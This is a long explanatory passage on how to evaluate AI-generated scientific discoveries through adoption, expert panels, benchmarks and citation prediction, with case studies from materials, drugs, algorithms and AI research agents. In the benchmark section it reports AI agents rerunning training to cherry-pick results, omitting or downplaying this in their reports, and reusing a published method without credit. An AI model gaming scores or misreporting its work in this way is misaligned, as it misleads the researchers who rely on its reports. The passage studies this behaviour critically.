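Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined each of the A-Lab's products in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. One recurring problem was that the predictions gave each element its own fixed positions in the crystal, while real crystals are often disordered, with two elements sharing positions at random. The ordered and disordered versions can have very similar X-ray patterns, and the disordered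 version was often already known. The automatic analysis could therefore report a known compound as new.

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do, while accepting that a person could analyse the X-ray data better. That defence is reasonable, but it makes adoption evidence only for the method, since a laboratory can copy the A-Lab's robots without endorsing any of the 41 compounds.

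Both 2023 papers collected hundreds of citations within two years, including some from their critics. The most visible later use of the GNoME list has been computational. The Materials Project, a public database that had supplied training data for GNoME, recalculated and added thousands of compounds from the list. That takes computer time, but far less effort than spending a year trying to grow a crystal. Neither list is yet known for a material in a commercial product.

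### Two drug candidates

Drug development is probably the most expensive form of adoption, and a drug candidate's progress sometimes doesn't match its citation count. Halicin is the best-known antibiotic candidate found with AI. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery*, Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on 2,335 molecules tested for their effect on *E. coli*, then used it to search a library of about 6,000 existing compounds. They identified halicin, which other researchers had investigated as a diabetes drug. It cured infections in mice, including one caused by bacteria that resisted every antibiotic tested. The paper has well over a thousand citations, but five years after it was published, halicin had not entered human trials.

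The drug rentosertib has a much smaller citation record but has got further in development. Insilico Medicine, a drug company that specialises in AI, used one set of models to choose a protein to target in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and another to design a molecule that blocks it. In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) report a 12-week trial in 71 patients in China. Patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 ml more air than at the start, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20.3 ml. Each group had only about 18 patients, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety, so the drug still needs larger trials.

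Halicin ranks first by citations but rentosertib by clinical progress. Rentosertib has fewer citations partly because its main papers appeared only in 2024 and 2025. But people who develop AI methods also cite the halicin paper as an early success for machine learning, and they can keep doing so whether or not anyone ever takes the drug.

Clinical progress also depends on more than a drug's merit. New antibiotics earn little because doctors hold them in reserve, so companies may be unwilling to pay for trials of even a good one. In the formula above, $B$ is small for the company even if it is large for patients. Halicin's lack of clinical progress is therefore weak evidence against the molecule.

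Insilico paid for rentosertib's development and had a strong interest in taking it forward, so the drug's entry into a trial partly reflected the company's decision to back its own product. Regulators, hospitals and patients also had to agree, but they had less to gain from proving that AI can design drugs. The trial's results are stronger evidence than the decision to run it, because outsiders can compare treated patients with the placebo group.

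Later trial stages seem to be a better test of AI-discovered drugs than early ones. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024) found that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules passed phase 1, which mainly tests safety. That is well above the industry's usual rate. In phase 2, which tests for signs that a drug works, about 40% passed, close to the usual rate, but only ten molecules had got that far. Even routine medical use is not conclusive evidence of a result's value, since some treatment guidelines cite studies from paper mills.

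### An activation function with two names

Software can spread much faster than a drug, and one of the most widely adopted products of an automated search is a single line of mathematics. Each unit in a neural network adds up its inputs and passes the total through an activation function. For years the standard choice was ReLU, which turns negative totals into 0 and leaves positive ones alone. In 2017 three researchers at Google, Prajit Ramachandran, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le, set up a search for something better and described it in *Searching for Activation Functions*. The search assembled candidate functions from simple components, trained a small image-recognition network with each one, and ranked them by the network's accuracy. The researchers called their preferred candidate Swish:

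$$\text{Swish}(x)=x\cdot\sigma(\beta x),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The number $\beta$ can be fixed or learned during training. With $\beta=1$, Swish gives about 1.76 for an input of 2 and about −0.27 for an input of −1, where ReLU would give 2 and 0. In one network designed for mobile phones, replacing ReLU with Swish raised accuracy on a standard image test by 0.9 percentage points.

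Swish is now in the main software libraries for machine learning. Meta's Llama and many other language models use a variant called SwiGLU. A programmer can try the function in minutes, so the first trials prove little. But language model developers measure accuracy after every change and have no reason to keep a function that doesn't help, so years of continued use by Google's competitors are good evidence that Swish works and matters.

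The adoption of Swish is not evidence that the function was new. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel had already proposed the version with $\beta=1$ in 2016, in *Gaussian Error Linear Units*, and called it the SiLU. Stefan Elfwing, Eiji Uchibe and Kenji Doya had tested it in game-playing programs in early 2017. PyTorch, one of the most popular libraries, calls the function SiLU, credits the 2016 paper with the name, and notes that it is also known as Swish.

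The search still deserves some of the credit for the adoption, even though the formula was old. The earlier papers had proposed the function alongside others or for a narrower purpose. The Google team compared it with alternatives on several large networks, and many people adopted it only after that. However, counting every use of SwiGLU as a use of an AI discovery would exaggerate AI's contribution.

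### Adoption by default and by the producer

AlphaDev, another Google DeepMind system, found faster ways to sort very short lists. It treated programming as a game in which each move adds one machine instruction, with rewards for correct and fast programs. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) reports a routine for sorting three items that takes 17 instructions instead of 18. Maintainers of the open-source LLVM project accepted AlphaDev's routines into its widely used C++ library. Google DeepMind described this as the first change to that part of the library in over a decade.

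The maintainers' decision to accept AlphaDev's sorting routines is informative because they had no stake in AlphaDev, and an error in such basic code could have broken an enormous number of programs. The billions of times a day that computers run the code add almost nothing to this evidence. That count measures the popularity of C++, since programmers who use the library get the routines automatically and most have never heard of AlphaDev's work on them.

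Adoption is also a poor measure of the size of the improvement. The library ran up to 70% faster on very short lists but only about 1.7% faster on lists of more than 250,000 items. Larger sorts call the short routines many times, so even a small saving adds up. Within weeks of AlphaDev's publication, Cassio Neri's *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023) offered improved routines for sorting three items. A default routine can stay in place after a better one exists, because replacing it takes another round of review.

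The most valuable reported uses of AlphaEvolve are inside Google, the company that made it. *AlphaEvolve*, by Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), describes a rule the system wrote for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that runs out of memory may still have idle processors that no further job can use. The new rule reduces this waste and recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. AlphaEvolve also sped up a calculation used in training Google's Gemini models, which cut their training time by 1%.

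Google's use of AlphaEvolve doesn't count as uptake, because Google also developed it. Its engineers didn't have to trust another organisation's claims, and the people who built the system could help them adapt it to their own problem. Google also sells AI, so it benefits from saying that its AI runs its data centres. It can choose which successes to announce, and outsiders would have no way to find out about any failures on other internal problems.

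Google's own use of AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule is better evidence than a press release. A bad rule would cost the company a great deal of money, and Google measured the effect across its own machines after testing the rule in a simulator. Its engineers preferred AlphaEvolve's short program to one based on a trained neural network, partly because they could read and debug it. So it is reasonable to believe that the rule works at Google. A company with different machines and jobs would have to test the rule itself to find out whether it helps. A single outside customer that paid for AlphaEvolve and renewed after a year would be better evidence than a second announcement from Google.

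### More code, few more users

These cases are all successes that somebody chose to write about. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied ordinary programming instead in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Code written with AI assistance isn't a research result, but it goes through similar steps from first draft to public use, and each step leaves a record.

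Demirer and colleagues compared developers who started using AI tools with similarly active developers from exactly one year earlier. Apparent non-users from the same week would have been a less reliable comparison group, because some of them were probably using AI undetected. The increases below are for developers who used all three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work unsupervised.

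| Measure | After adoption, as a multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. An evaluator who looked only at coding activity would have overestimated the increase in releases.

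Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. Its key parameter is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other. At 1 or above, enough code could make up for any shortage of reviewers. They estimate it at 0.25, which is very low. If the two inputs have equal weight and both start at 1, one stage of such a model produces

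$$Y=\left(\tfrac12X^{-3}+\tfrac12H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where $X$ is the incoming work and $H$ is human effort. (The exponent comes from the elasticity, since $(0.25-1)/0.25=-3$.) If $X$ rises to 2.8 and $H$ stays at 1, $Y$ rises to only about 1.24. If $X$ becomes infinite, $Y$ stops at about 1.26. The equal weights are an assumption made for this example, but with any weights there is a ceiling, and only more human effort or a machine that can do the later work will raise it.

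Demirer and colleagues then looked at whether people used the extra software. They tracked four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and the Google Play Store, and measured use by downloads or number of ratings. New apps had become more common since mid-2025, to varying degrees. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces, and a growing share had hardly any users.

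The extra apps may be worse than the earlier ones, or people may not have had time to find them. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which, and evaluators face the same difficulty with OpenAI's unread theorems. The data also leave out software that companies write for themselves, where AI could be doing more good. But if research follows the same pattern, a laboratory that produces ten times as many results should not expect ten times the adoption. A fall in the share of its results that people adopt would then partly reflect how busy the adopters are.

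### An enzyme system with no use yet

The most disputed biological discovery of 2026 is not yet ready for anyone to adopt. On 23 September, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its Claude agents had found an unusual pattern in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The system, called ART, has three parts: an enzyme of a kind that copies RNA into DNA, a partner gene, and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that became the basis of modern gene editing.

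About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They collected more than 200,000 enzymes, selected 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues then tested ART in the laboratory and found that the repeats appear as separate pieces of RNA when the virus infects a bacterium (*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*). This suggests that the repeats do something, but nobody knows what. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) also quotes the report's admission that its authors had not shown the enzyme to be active.

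Some biologists think the hard part is still to come. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) describes a widely shared post arguing that finding odd clusters of genes is often easy and that the real discovery is working out what they do. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. But Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, told Anthropic that the finding was intriguing and deserved further study. The two views are compatible, since a pattern can be worth investigating and still turn out to be useless.

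The pattern's novelty is also disputed. According to a 2026 article in The Irish Times about how far the discovery was Claude's own work, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said the finding matched work the Copenhagen team had been sharing with Claude. The team had studied the enzymes for four years and known about the repeats for more than one, but had published none of it. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of ART, that Claude was not trained on users' conversations, and that its biologists have no access to them. Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but suspects that human knowledge and direction played a larger part than the company implied.

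Both sides could be right about the facts. Several specialists could have known about the system even though a literature search would find nothing, and an AI system or a referee can check only published work. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that many in the field did know about it. If so, ART was not new, even if nobody had published it.

Adoption can't settle the dispute, and it will take a long time to establish whether ART matters. Japanese researchers first noticed CRISPR's repeats in 1987. Biologists turned the system into a gene-editing tool in 2012, and regulators approved the first treatment based on it in 2023. Work on ART might go faster, particularly if AI systems help with the experiments, or ART might never be useful. If laboratories start to work on it, they will probably cite Anthropic's report, because Anthropic published first. The Copenhagen team would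 then get few of those citations, even if it was the first to see the repeats.

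## Expert panels and benchmark scores compared with uptake

Biologists may need years to find out whether ART matters. Funders, editors and AI companies want answers sooner, and they usually get them from an expert panel or a benchmark score. In a few studies, researchers have compared one of these quick judgements with a later or harder test of the same work.

### One conference, two committees

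The best-known test of a panel took place in 2014 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The conference's chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. The committees reached different decisions on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, about a quarter (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*).

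The two committees agreed mostly on which papers to reject. One accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 papers were on both lists, so a different committee would have replaced about half of the programme. If the committees had chosen at random, they would have shared only about 23.5% of their choices, so the reviewers did better than chance. The estimate of one half is uncertain because it depends on so few papers. Cortes and Lawrence put the share that would have stayed the same between 38% and 62%. But when the conference repeated the experiment in 2021, about half of the accepted papers would again have changed, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

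Cortes and Lawrence trace the inconsistency to individual opinion. They split each score into three parts: the opinion shared by the paper's reviewers, the reviewer's general generosity, and the reviewer's individual opinion of the paper. After they removed generosity, shared and individual opinion each accounted for about half of the variation.

Even if the committees had agreed, that would not have proved them right, because two committees that both ranked papers by the length of their reference lists would agree perfectly. So Cortes and Lawrence waited seven years and compared the review scores with the logarithm of each paper's citation count. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. For the 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers that they found published elsewhere or posted online, it was 0.22. They conclude that the process was good at identifying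 poor papers and bad at identifying good ones, although a correlation of 0.22 is only weak support for the first claim. One rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

Part of the difference between the correlations of 0.05 and 0.22 may come from how the groups were formed. Accepted papers nearly all have high scores, and a narrow range lowers the correlation, as it does with REF grades. Rejected papers ranged from near misses to papers with no real chance of acceptance, so their scores varied more.

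The reviewers had also answered a separate question about whether a paper might have a major impact. Among accepted papers, their answers correlated at 0.16 with later citations. The best predictor was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that confidence reflects how clearly a paper is written, and that clear papers get cited more. If that's right, reviewer confidence will be less useful for predicting citations of AI-generated papers, because a language model can write clearly about a bad experiment.

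### How noise hides agreement

A weak correlation between panel scores and citations doesn't prove that they track different things, since noise in either measure weakens the correlation. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that isn't noise. One way to estimate it is to measure the same papers twice, independently, and correlate the results. If the noise in one measure is unrelated to the noise in the other, then

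$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\times\sqrt{R_1\times R_2}$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation that noiseless measures would have, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two reliabilities. Unrelated noise doesn't change how far the two measures move together, but it spreads each of them out, and a correlation is the shared movement divided by both spreads.

Suppose the true correlation between a panel's judgement and citations is 0.6, the panel's reliability is 0.5 and the citation count's reliability is 0.8. The observed correlation is then 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.8) = 0.6 × 0.632, or about 0.38. Anyone who took 0.38 as the true correlation would underestimate it by more than a third.

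In the NeurIPS experiment, the two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.55, which can serve as the panel's reliability. If the reliability of citations is again 0.8 (a guess), a perfect true correlation between scores and citations would be measured as only 0.66. The measured correlation of 0.22 for rejected papers would then correspond to a true correlation of about 0.33, and the 0.05 for accepted papers to about 0.08.

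However, a reliability of 0.55 is too high for the accepted papers alone. Their scores vary less but the reviewers are just as noisy, so noise makes up a larger share of the variation. With a reliability of 0.2, the corrected figure would be about 0.13. Noise alone therefore doesn't seem to explain why accepted papers' scores were so uninformative, though with only 414 papers, the true relationship could be somewhat stronger.

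Noise matters more for the question about impact. The committees' answers to it correlated at only 0.27 with each other, so the observed correlation of 0.16 could correspond to a true correlation of about 0.34. Reviewers as a group may have had some sense of which papers would matter, but a single committee's answer was too noisy to predict much about a single paper.

The correction can also overstate the correlation, because it assumes that a panel and later authors make unrelated mistakes. If a fashionable topic impresses both, the hype raises the observed correlation, and dividing by the reliabilities inflates it further.

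### AI ideas before and after the work

Carrying out the research a panel liked is a faster test of its opinion than waiting for citations. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did this for research ideas about language models in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. In their earlier study, experts who didn't know where the ideas came from had rated AI ideas above those of human experts. The AI ideas came from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024.

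For the new study, 43 researchers each picked topics they knew, and Si and colleagues randomly assigned each of them an idea from those topics. AI generated 24 of the ideas and humans wrote 19. The researchers could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper on the results. Then 58 reviewers, who again didn't know whose ideas they were, rated the papers and the code. The table gives average scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

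| Measure | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas kept almost the same scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness, and lost about 0.6 points on the overall score. They finished ahead on every measure, but that lead is uncertain. It is statistically significant for excitement, effectiveness and the overall score if every review counts as a separate observation, but not for any measure if each idea counts once, which is the safer method because reviews of the same paper aren't independent.

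The people who worked on AI ideas spent less time, an average of 94 hours against 113 for the other group, which may have put those ideas at a slight disadvantage. But reviewers rated code quality the same in both groups and found the papers about equally faithful to the original ideas. Another 23 people signed up but didn't finish, one because the idea was too vague to carry out and the rest for personal reasons.

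Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so the final scores are a poor guide to the quality of current models' ideas. The finding about the judges is more durable. Experts who read a proposal had to guess whether the method would work, and they overrated the AI ideas in particular. Scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated on most measures, and the correlation was moderately negative for excitement about the AI ideas.

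This compares a panel that had only a proposal with a panel that had results, so it doesn't test panels against uptake. It is a reason to trust panels more once the experiments have been done, though the next case shows that reviewers with a finished paper can also miss a lot.

### What one acceptance showed

In 2025 the company Sakana AI and its academic partners tested whether a paper written entirely by AI could pass peer review. With the organisers' permission, they submitted three papers to a workshop at ICLR, another leading machine learning conference. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated but not which ones. They gave one of the three papers scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance. The team then withdrew it, as agreed in advance, so those scores can't be compared with an ordinary citation record.

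The paper tested a way of training neural networks to handle new combinations of familiar parts, and reported that the method didn't help. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), the team's own account, reviews the paper more frankly than the workshop did. When the team examined the code, they found that about 57% of the test examples might also be in the training data. Such overlap is a serious flaw in a study of how well models handle new material, because a model can get repeated examples right by remembering them. The paper's own graph also contradicted its claim about two models. The workshop's reviewers had focused on other weaknesses, such as the thin motivation for the method and the artificial data. The team considered the paper a borderline accept for the workshop and judged all three papers unfit for a main conference.

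People chose which papers to submit but didn't edit them. The team picked three of about 40 ideas the system proposed, ran the whole process several times for each, and submitted the best manuscript from each set. The team says it wanted to find out whether the system could get at least one paper through review, not how often it would succeed.

The workshop was also easy to get into. Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* quotes information scientist Jodi Schneider as saying that a mediocre graduate student would get one paper in three into a venue that accepts 70% of submissions. At a 70% acceptance rate, about two of three average papers would be accepted.

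The acceptance showed that a system could produce, without human editing, a paper that competent reviewers would accept for a workshop. That was new in 2025, but the acceptance was only weak evidence that the finding was correct and no evidence that it mattered. Intology, another AI company, later met a higher standard when its system Zochi got a paper into the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language technology, although people helped to prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

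Cheap papers weaken this kind of evidence further. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that a developer can submit many papers and announce the acceptances without mentioning the rest. Suppose a system's papers are so weak that each has only a 5% chance of acceptance. With 60 submissions, the chance of at least one acceptance is $1-0.95^{60}$, or about 95%. One of the AI Scientist's developers put the cost of a paper at around $140, so all 60 would cost about $8,400. An acceptance means little unless the developer also discloses how many papers it submitted and how many it discarded before submission.

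### Judges who had answered the question themselves

Kirgis and colleagues used a stricter panel in what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an AI agent the central question from each of two NeurIPS 2026 submissions. The papers were not yet public, so the agent couldn't look up the answers. The papers' own authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agent's work as though they were reviewing it for the conference.

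One question was about the personas that language models can adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that predicts from tables of data receives data unlike its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate computing budget. They completed the engineering, including literature reviews and hundreds of experiments, almost without help.

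The authors rejected both papers, giving the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the tables paper 1. In the tables study, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Neither agent spent half of its budget for model use.

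Both reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and both had an answer of their own that they might have preferred. There were also only two papers. But the faults were not subtle, and an AI reviewer that the agent could consult had already pointed out many of them. The AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, though two bad papers are too few to show whether it was a good judge or would have rejected any paper. Another run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in place of Claude, had nearly all the same problems.

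A rejected paper can still contain something useful. The personas agent found that training a model only on the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more broadly, and the reviewers thought this potentially interesting. Uptake can show the value of a finding like that when a panel's overall score does not, because a later author can use one experiment and ignore the rest of the paper.

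Kirgis and colleagues also asked twelve of their collaborators for predictions before the results were in. The median estimate of the chance of at least a weak acceptance was 30%, which is consistent with the two rejections. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about the engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. Specialists in AI research misjudged what a current system could do, which is a reason to be cautious about panels that rate AI results from a description.

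### A score for matching a human method

Benchmarks replace the panel's opinion with a measurement. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The human method, SDPO, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

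Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, while Claude Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Sol's method made training much slower, and the 15% figure comes from comparing results after similar amounts of training time. A more generous assessment gave 35%, and someone who cares only about the final quality of the model could reasonably prefer that figure.

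The agents' reports were misleading. Both models had repeated almost identical training runs so that chance variation would eventually produce a good-looking result. In its working notes, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model during training). It mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out of its own. Even if a method is useless, when its scores have a standard deviation of one point across runs, the best of ten runs will on average score about 1.5 points above the true level.

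Both reports also exaggerated how new the methods were. Neither problem would have been visible from the score alone. Owen and Bye report that researchers had to check each result, which takes back some of the time the benchmark saves. Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant cheating of this kind, and their agents tended to abandon attractive claims in favour of honest negative results. This may be because their agents had no single number to raise, but a handful of runs is too few to tell.

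The test also began to lose validity before Epoch AI had written it up, because newer models had probably learned about SDPO in training. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the best score with a method built from a partial copy of SDPO, and it didn't mention the source. Its score therefore measures memory and engineering more than discovery. An evaluator who counted references in Astra's report would also have missed this use of SDPO.

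A fixed score measures how well a method performs on a stated goal. Two laboratories that use the same starting model, tasks and amount of computing should get about the same score, whatever they think of the method or its inventor, and no expert panel can offer that consistency. But the score doesn't show whether the goal was worth pursuing. For example, a benchmark for anti-rust coatings might count the hours until rust first appears in salt spray. The highest-scoring coating might work only on an alloy that no shipyard uses, and its score wouldn't show this.

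The same limit applies to SDPO, the human method in Epoch AI's test. A model that matched SDPO's whole gain would be impressive, but the gain matters only if other developers go on to train their models with SDPO or a method derived from it, which the test doesn't measure.

### Grading problems before anyone solves them

One way around this is to choose goals that people already care about. Epoch AI did so with *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a benchmark of unsolved mathematical problems that it launched in full in July 2026. Working mathematicians proposed the problems, and an editorial board decided which were notable enough to include. The board consists of Dan Romik, Daniel Litt and Thomas Bloom, who runs the database of Erdős problems. Each problem has a grade for significance before any system attempts it. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines four tiers.

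| Tier | What puts a problem there |
|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | At least ten years old, and at least two independent teams have worked on it. It connects to broader questions but isn't a priority for any large research programme. |
| Solid result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy if problems like this were their typical output. Few people outside the subfield would pay attention to a solution. |
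| Major advance | The typical person in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note and probably make time to learn the outline of the solution. |
| Breakthrough | The typical mathematician in any area would want to know. The solution could be among the year's best results in all of mathematics. |

The benchmark's upper tiers are an expert panel's forecasts of how much attention a solution will get. "Major advance" means that the board expects many researchers in a field such as number theory to read about the solution. These forecasts are untested opinion, but somebody could test them by recording, a few years after each solution, how many people outside the subfield had read or used it.

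Epoch AI's grading has an advantage over an ordinary panel because the graders fix a problem's tier before anyone knows who will solve it. A famous laboratory therefore can't get a higher grade by publicizing its solution. Epoch AI also chose the lower tier when several seemed plausible, to avoid having to downgrade a problem after it was solved. However, Bloom says in the Epoch AI commentary that mathematicians' tastes vary widely, including within the board, and expects every mathematician to find some of the choices baffling.

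The grade also applies to the problem rather than the solution, so two solutions to the same problem get the same tier even if one is a clever search and the other introduces a method that people will use for decades. Mathematicians care about that difference, as the argument over the quasi-Riemann hypothesis showed.

A program checks every answer, so the benchmark includes only problems whose solutions a program can test. Most ask for a specific object, such as a whole-number solution to an equation. A program can confirm that an object has the right properties, but not that no such object exists. Epoch AI acknowledges that this restriction excludes very many important questions, and that AI may turn out to be especially good at the kind that remains. It also guesses that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution that the programs could accept. A low number of solved problems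 would therefore be hard to interpret.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first solution, to a problem in the lowest tier. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that three other models, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, could also solve it at least some of the time. The tier gave readers a fairly modest estimate of the result's value before anyone could have cited it. Epoch AI retires each problem once an AI system has solved it, because a later solution wouldn't be a discovery. It also doesn't publish percentage scores for systems. This makes the benchmark more useful than most for judging results, but less useful for ranking models.

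### The best case for panels and for uptake

A panel can judge a result before anyone has cited it, and in far less time than it takes to try the result out. In the study by Si and colleagues, the 181 reviews took about 160 hours in total, while the projects themselves took about 4,400. Even the inconsistent committees at NeurIPS did better than a lottery, and their scores gave some indication of which rejected papers would be ignored. Someone who has to choose 20 of 700 results for closer study this month has few other ways to decide.

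Expert review is also the only one of these measures that can be relied on to identify results that already exist. Google DeepMind's study of Erdős problems used specialists for this. Nguyen recognised that the main contribution of the agent's tables paper repeated earlier work, and could name that work. Citations wouldn't reveal the repetition, and neither would a benchmark unless its designers had searched the literature beforehand.

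The quality of the panel matters a lot. Nguyen had spent months on the question, while the reviewers in the study by Si and colleagues spent an average of 52 minutes on each paper. NeurIPS doesn't expect its reviewers to verify every line. A reviewer who approves a false result usually loses nothing and may never learn of the mistake.

People who build on a result do have something to lose, which is the main argument for uptake. They also make their decisions after seeing what the result does in practice, as the second panel did in the study by Si and colleagues. And there can be many more of them than any panel could hold. If two judges' scores have a correlation of $r$, then the averages of two separate groups of $k$ independent judges have a correlation of

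$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

If the scores of two individual judges correlate at $r=0.5$, the average scores of two groups of three would correlate at 0.75, and those of two groups of 20 at 0.95. Independent decisions by 20 teams to use a result are therefore a more reliable test of it than any conference's review.

At NeurIPS, half of the variation in scores was common to a paper's reviewers, so the correlation between two reviewers' scores ($r$) was about 0.5. Each committee assigned at least three reviewers to a paper. If those reviewers were independent, the committees' average scores should have had a correlation of at least 0.75, but the actual correlation was 0.55. (Cortes and Lawrence see no conflict, because they compare 0.55 with the value for single reviewers.) Reviewers on the same committee discuss a paper and may move towards each other's opinions, in which case three reviewers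 provide less information than three independent judges.

Authors who cite a paper also influence each other. They find papers through other people's reference lists, and Teplitskiy and colleagues showed that citation counts can affect their opinion of a paper's quality. An evaluator should therefore count the separate teams that chose to use a result rather than their papers or citations. Three of the nine outside papers on OpenAI's zero-free strip are by Liu, so the nine represent at most seven independent decisions to work on it.

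## Predicting citations and training AI systems to earn them

The two-year citation count for OpenAI's October manuscripts won't be available until 2028, and an idea that nobody has worked on has no count at all. Some researchers therefore use predicted uptake, which is a model's estimate of how many citations a paper or idea will get. The model produces an estimate in seconds, so the estimate can also serve as a reward in training, and two teams have used it to train systems that propose research ideas.

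Citations seem to be a better target for prediction than reviewers' opinions. In *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research*, Höpner and colleagues (2025) tried to predict both for papers on the reviewing site OpenReview and had more success with citation counts. A simple model that used only titles and abstracts did better than language models acting as reviewers, but was less consistent than human reviewers. Prediction was harder from a paper's hypothesis alone than from the full text, which suggests that it will be harder to score ideas before the work is done.

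### A judge trained on pairs of papers

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, began with a language model that compares papers. They took 2.1 million papers posted on arXiv up to 2024 and paired papers from the same subcategory and about the same date. They kept a pair only if one paper led by at least eight citations and by at least 30% of the higher count. A pair with 40 and 30 citations would be excluded, because the gap of 10 is only 25% of 40. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

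The model, called Scientific Judge, sees both titles, abstracts and dates, writes out its reasoning, and names the paper it expects to have more citations. In training it makes eight attempts at each pair. Each attempt earns a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the training compares that reward with those of the whole group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

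Suppose six of the eight attempts are right. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets a score of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. Training makes reasoning with a positive score more likely and reasoning with a negative score less likely. If all eight attempts give the same answer, the model learns nothing from that pair.

Tong and colleagues tested the judge on 1,000 pairs of papers that it had not seen in training. In each pair, one paper had at least twice as many citations as the other and led by at least 32, which made these cases clearer than the training pairs. An answer counted as correct only if the judge picked the more-cited paper in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25%. The best version scored 82.7%, up from 69.7% before training.

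OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general model without this training, scored 81.6%. The difference is 11 pairs in 1,000, which could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.4 was ahead in computer science and behind in physics and mathematics. A general model therefore already has most of this skill, and the citation data mainly helped a smaller open model catch up.

A model could also do well by remembering which papers became famous. To test this, Tong and colleagues used 904 pairs of papers from 2025, all later than the training pairs, and the judge scored 83.1%. It scored 81.4% on the 194 pairs that appeared after the release of the model it was built from, so memory can't be the main explanation. It scored lower, 70.6%, on 160 pairs of biology preprints, but it hadn't trained on any papers from that source.

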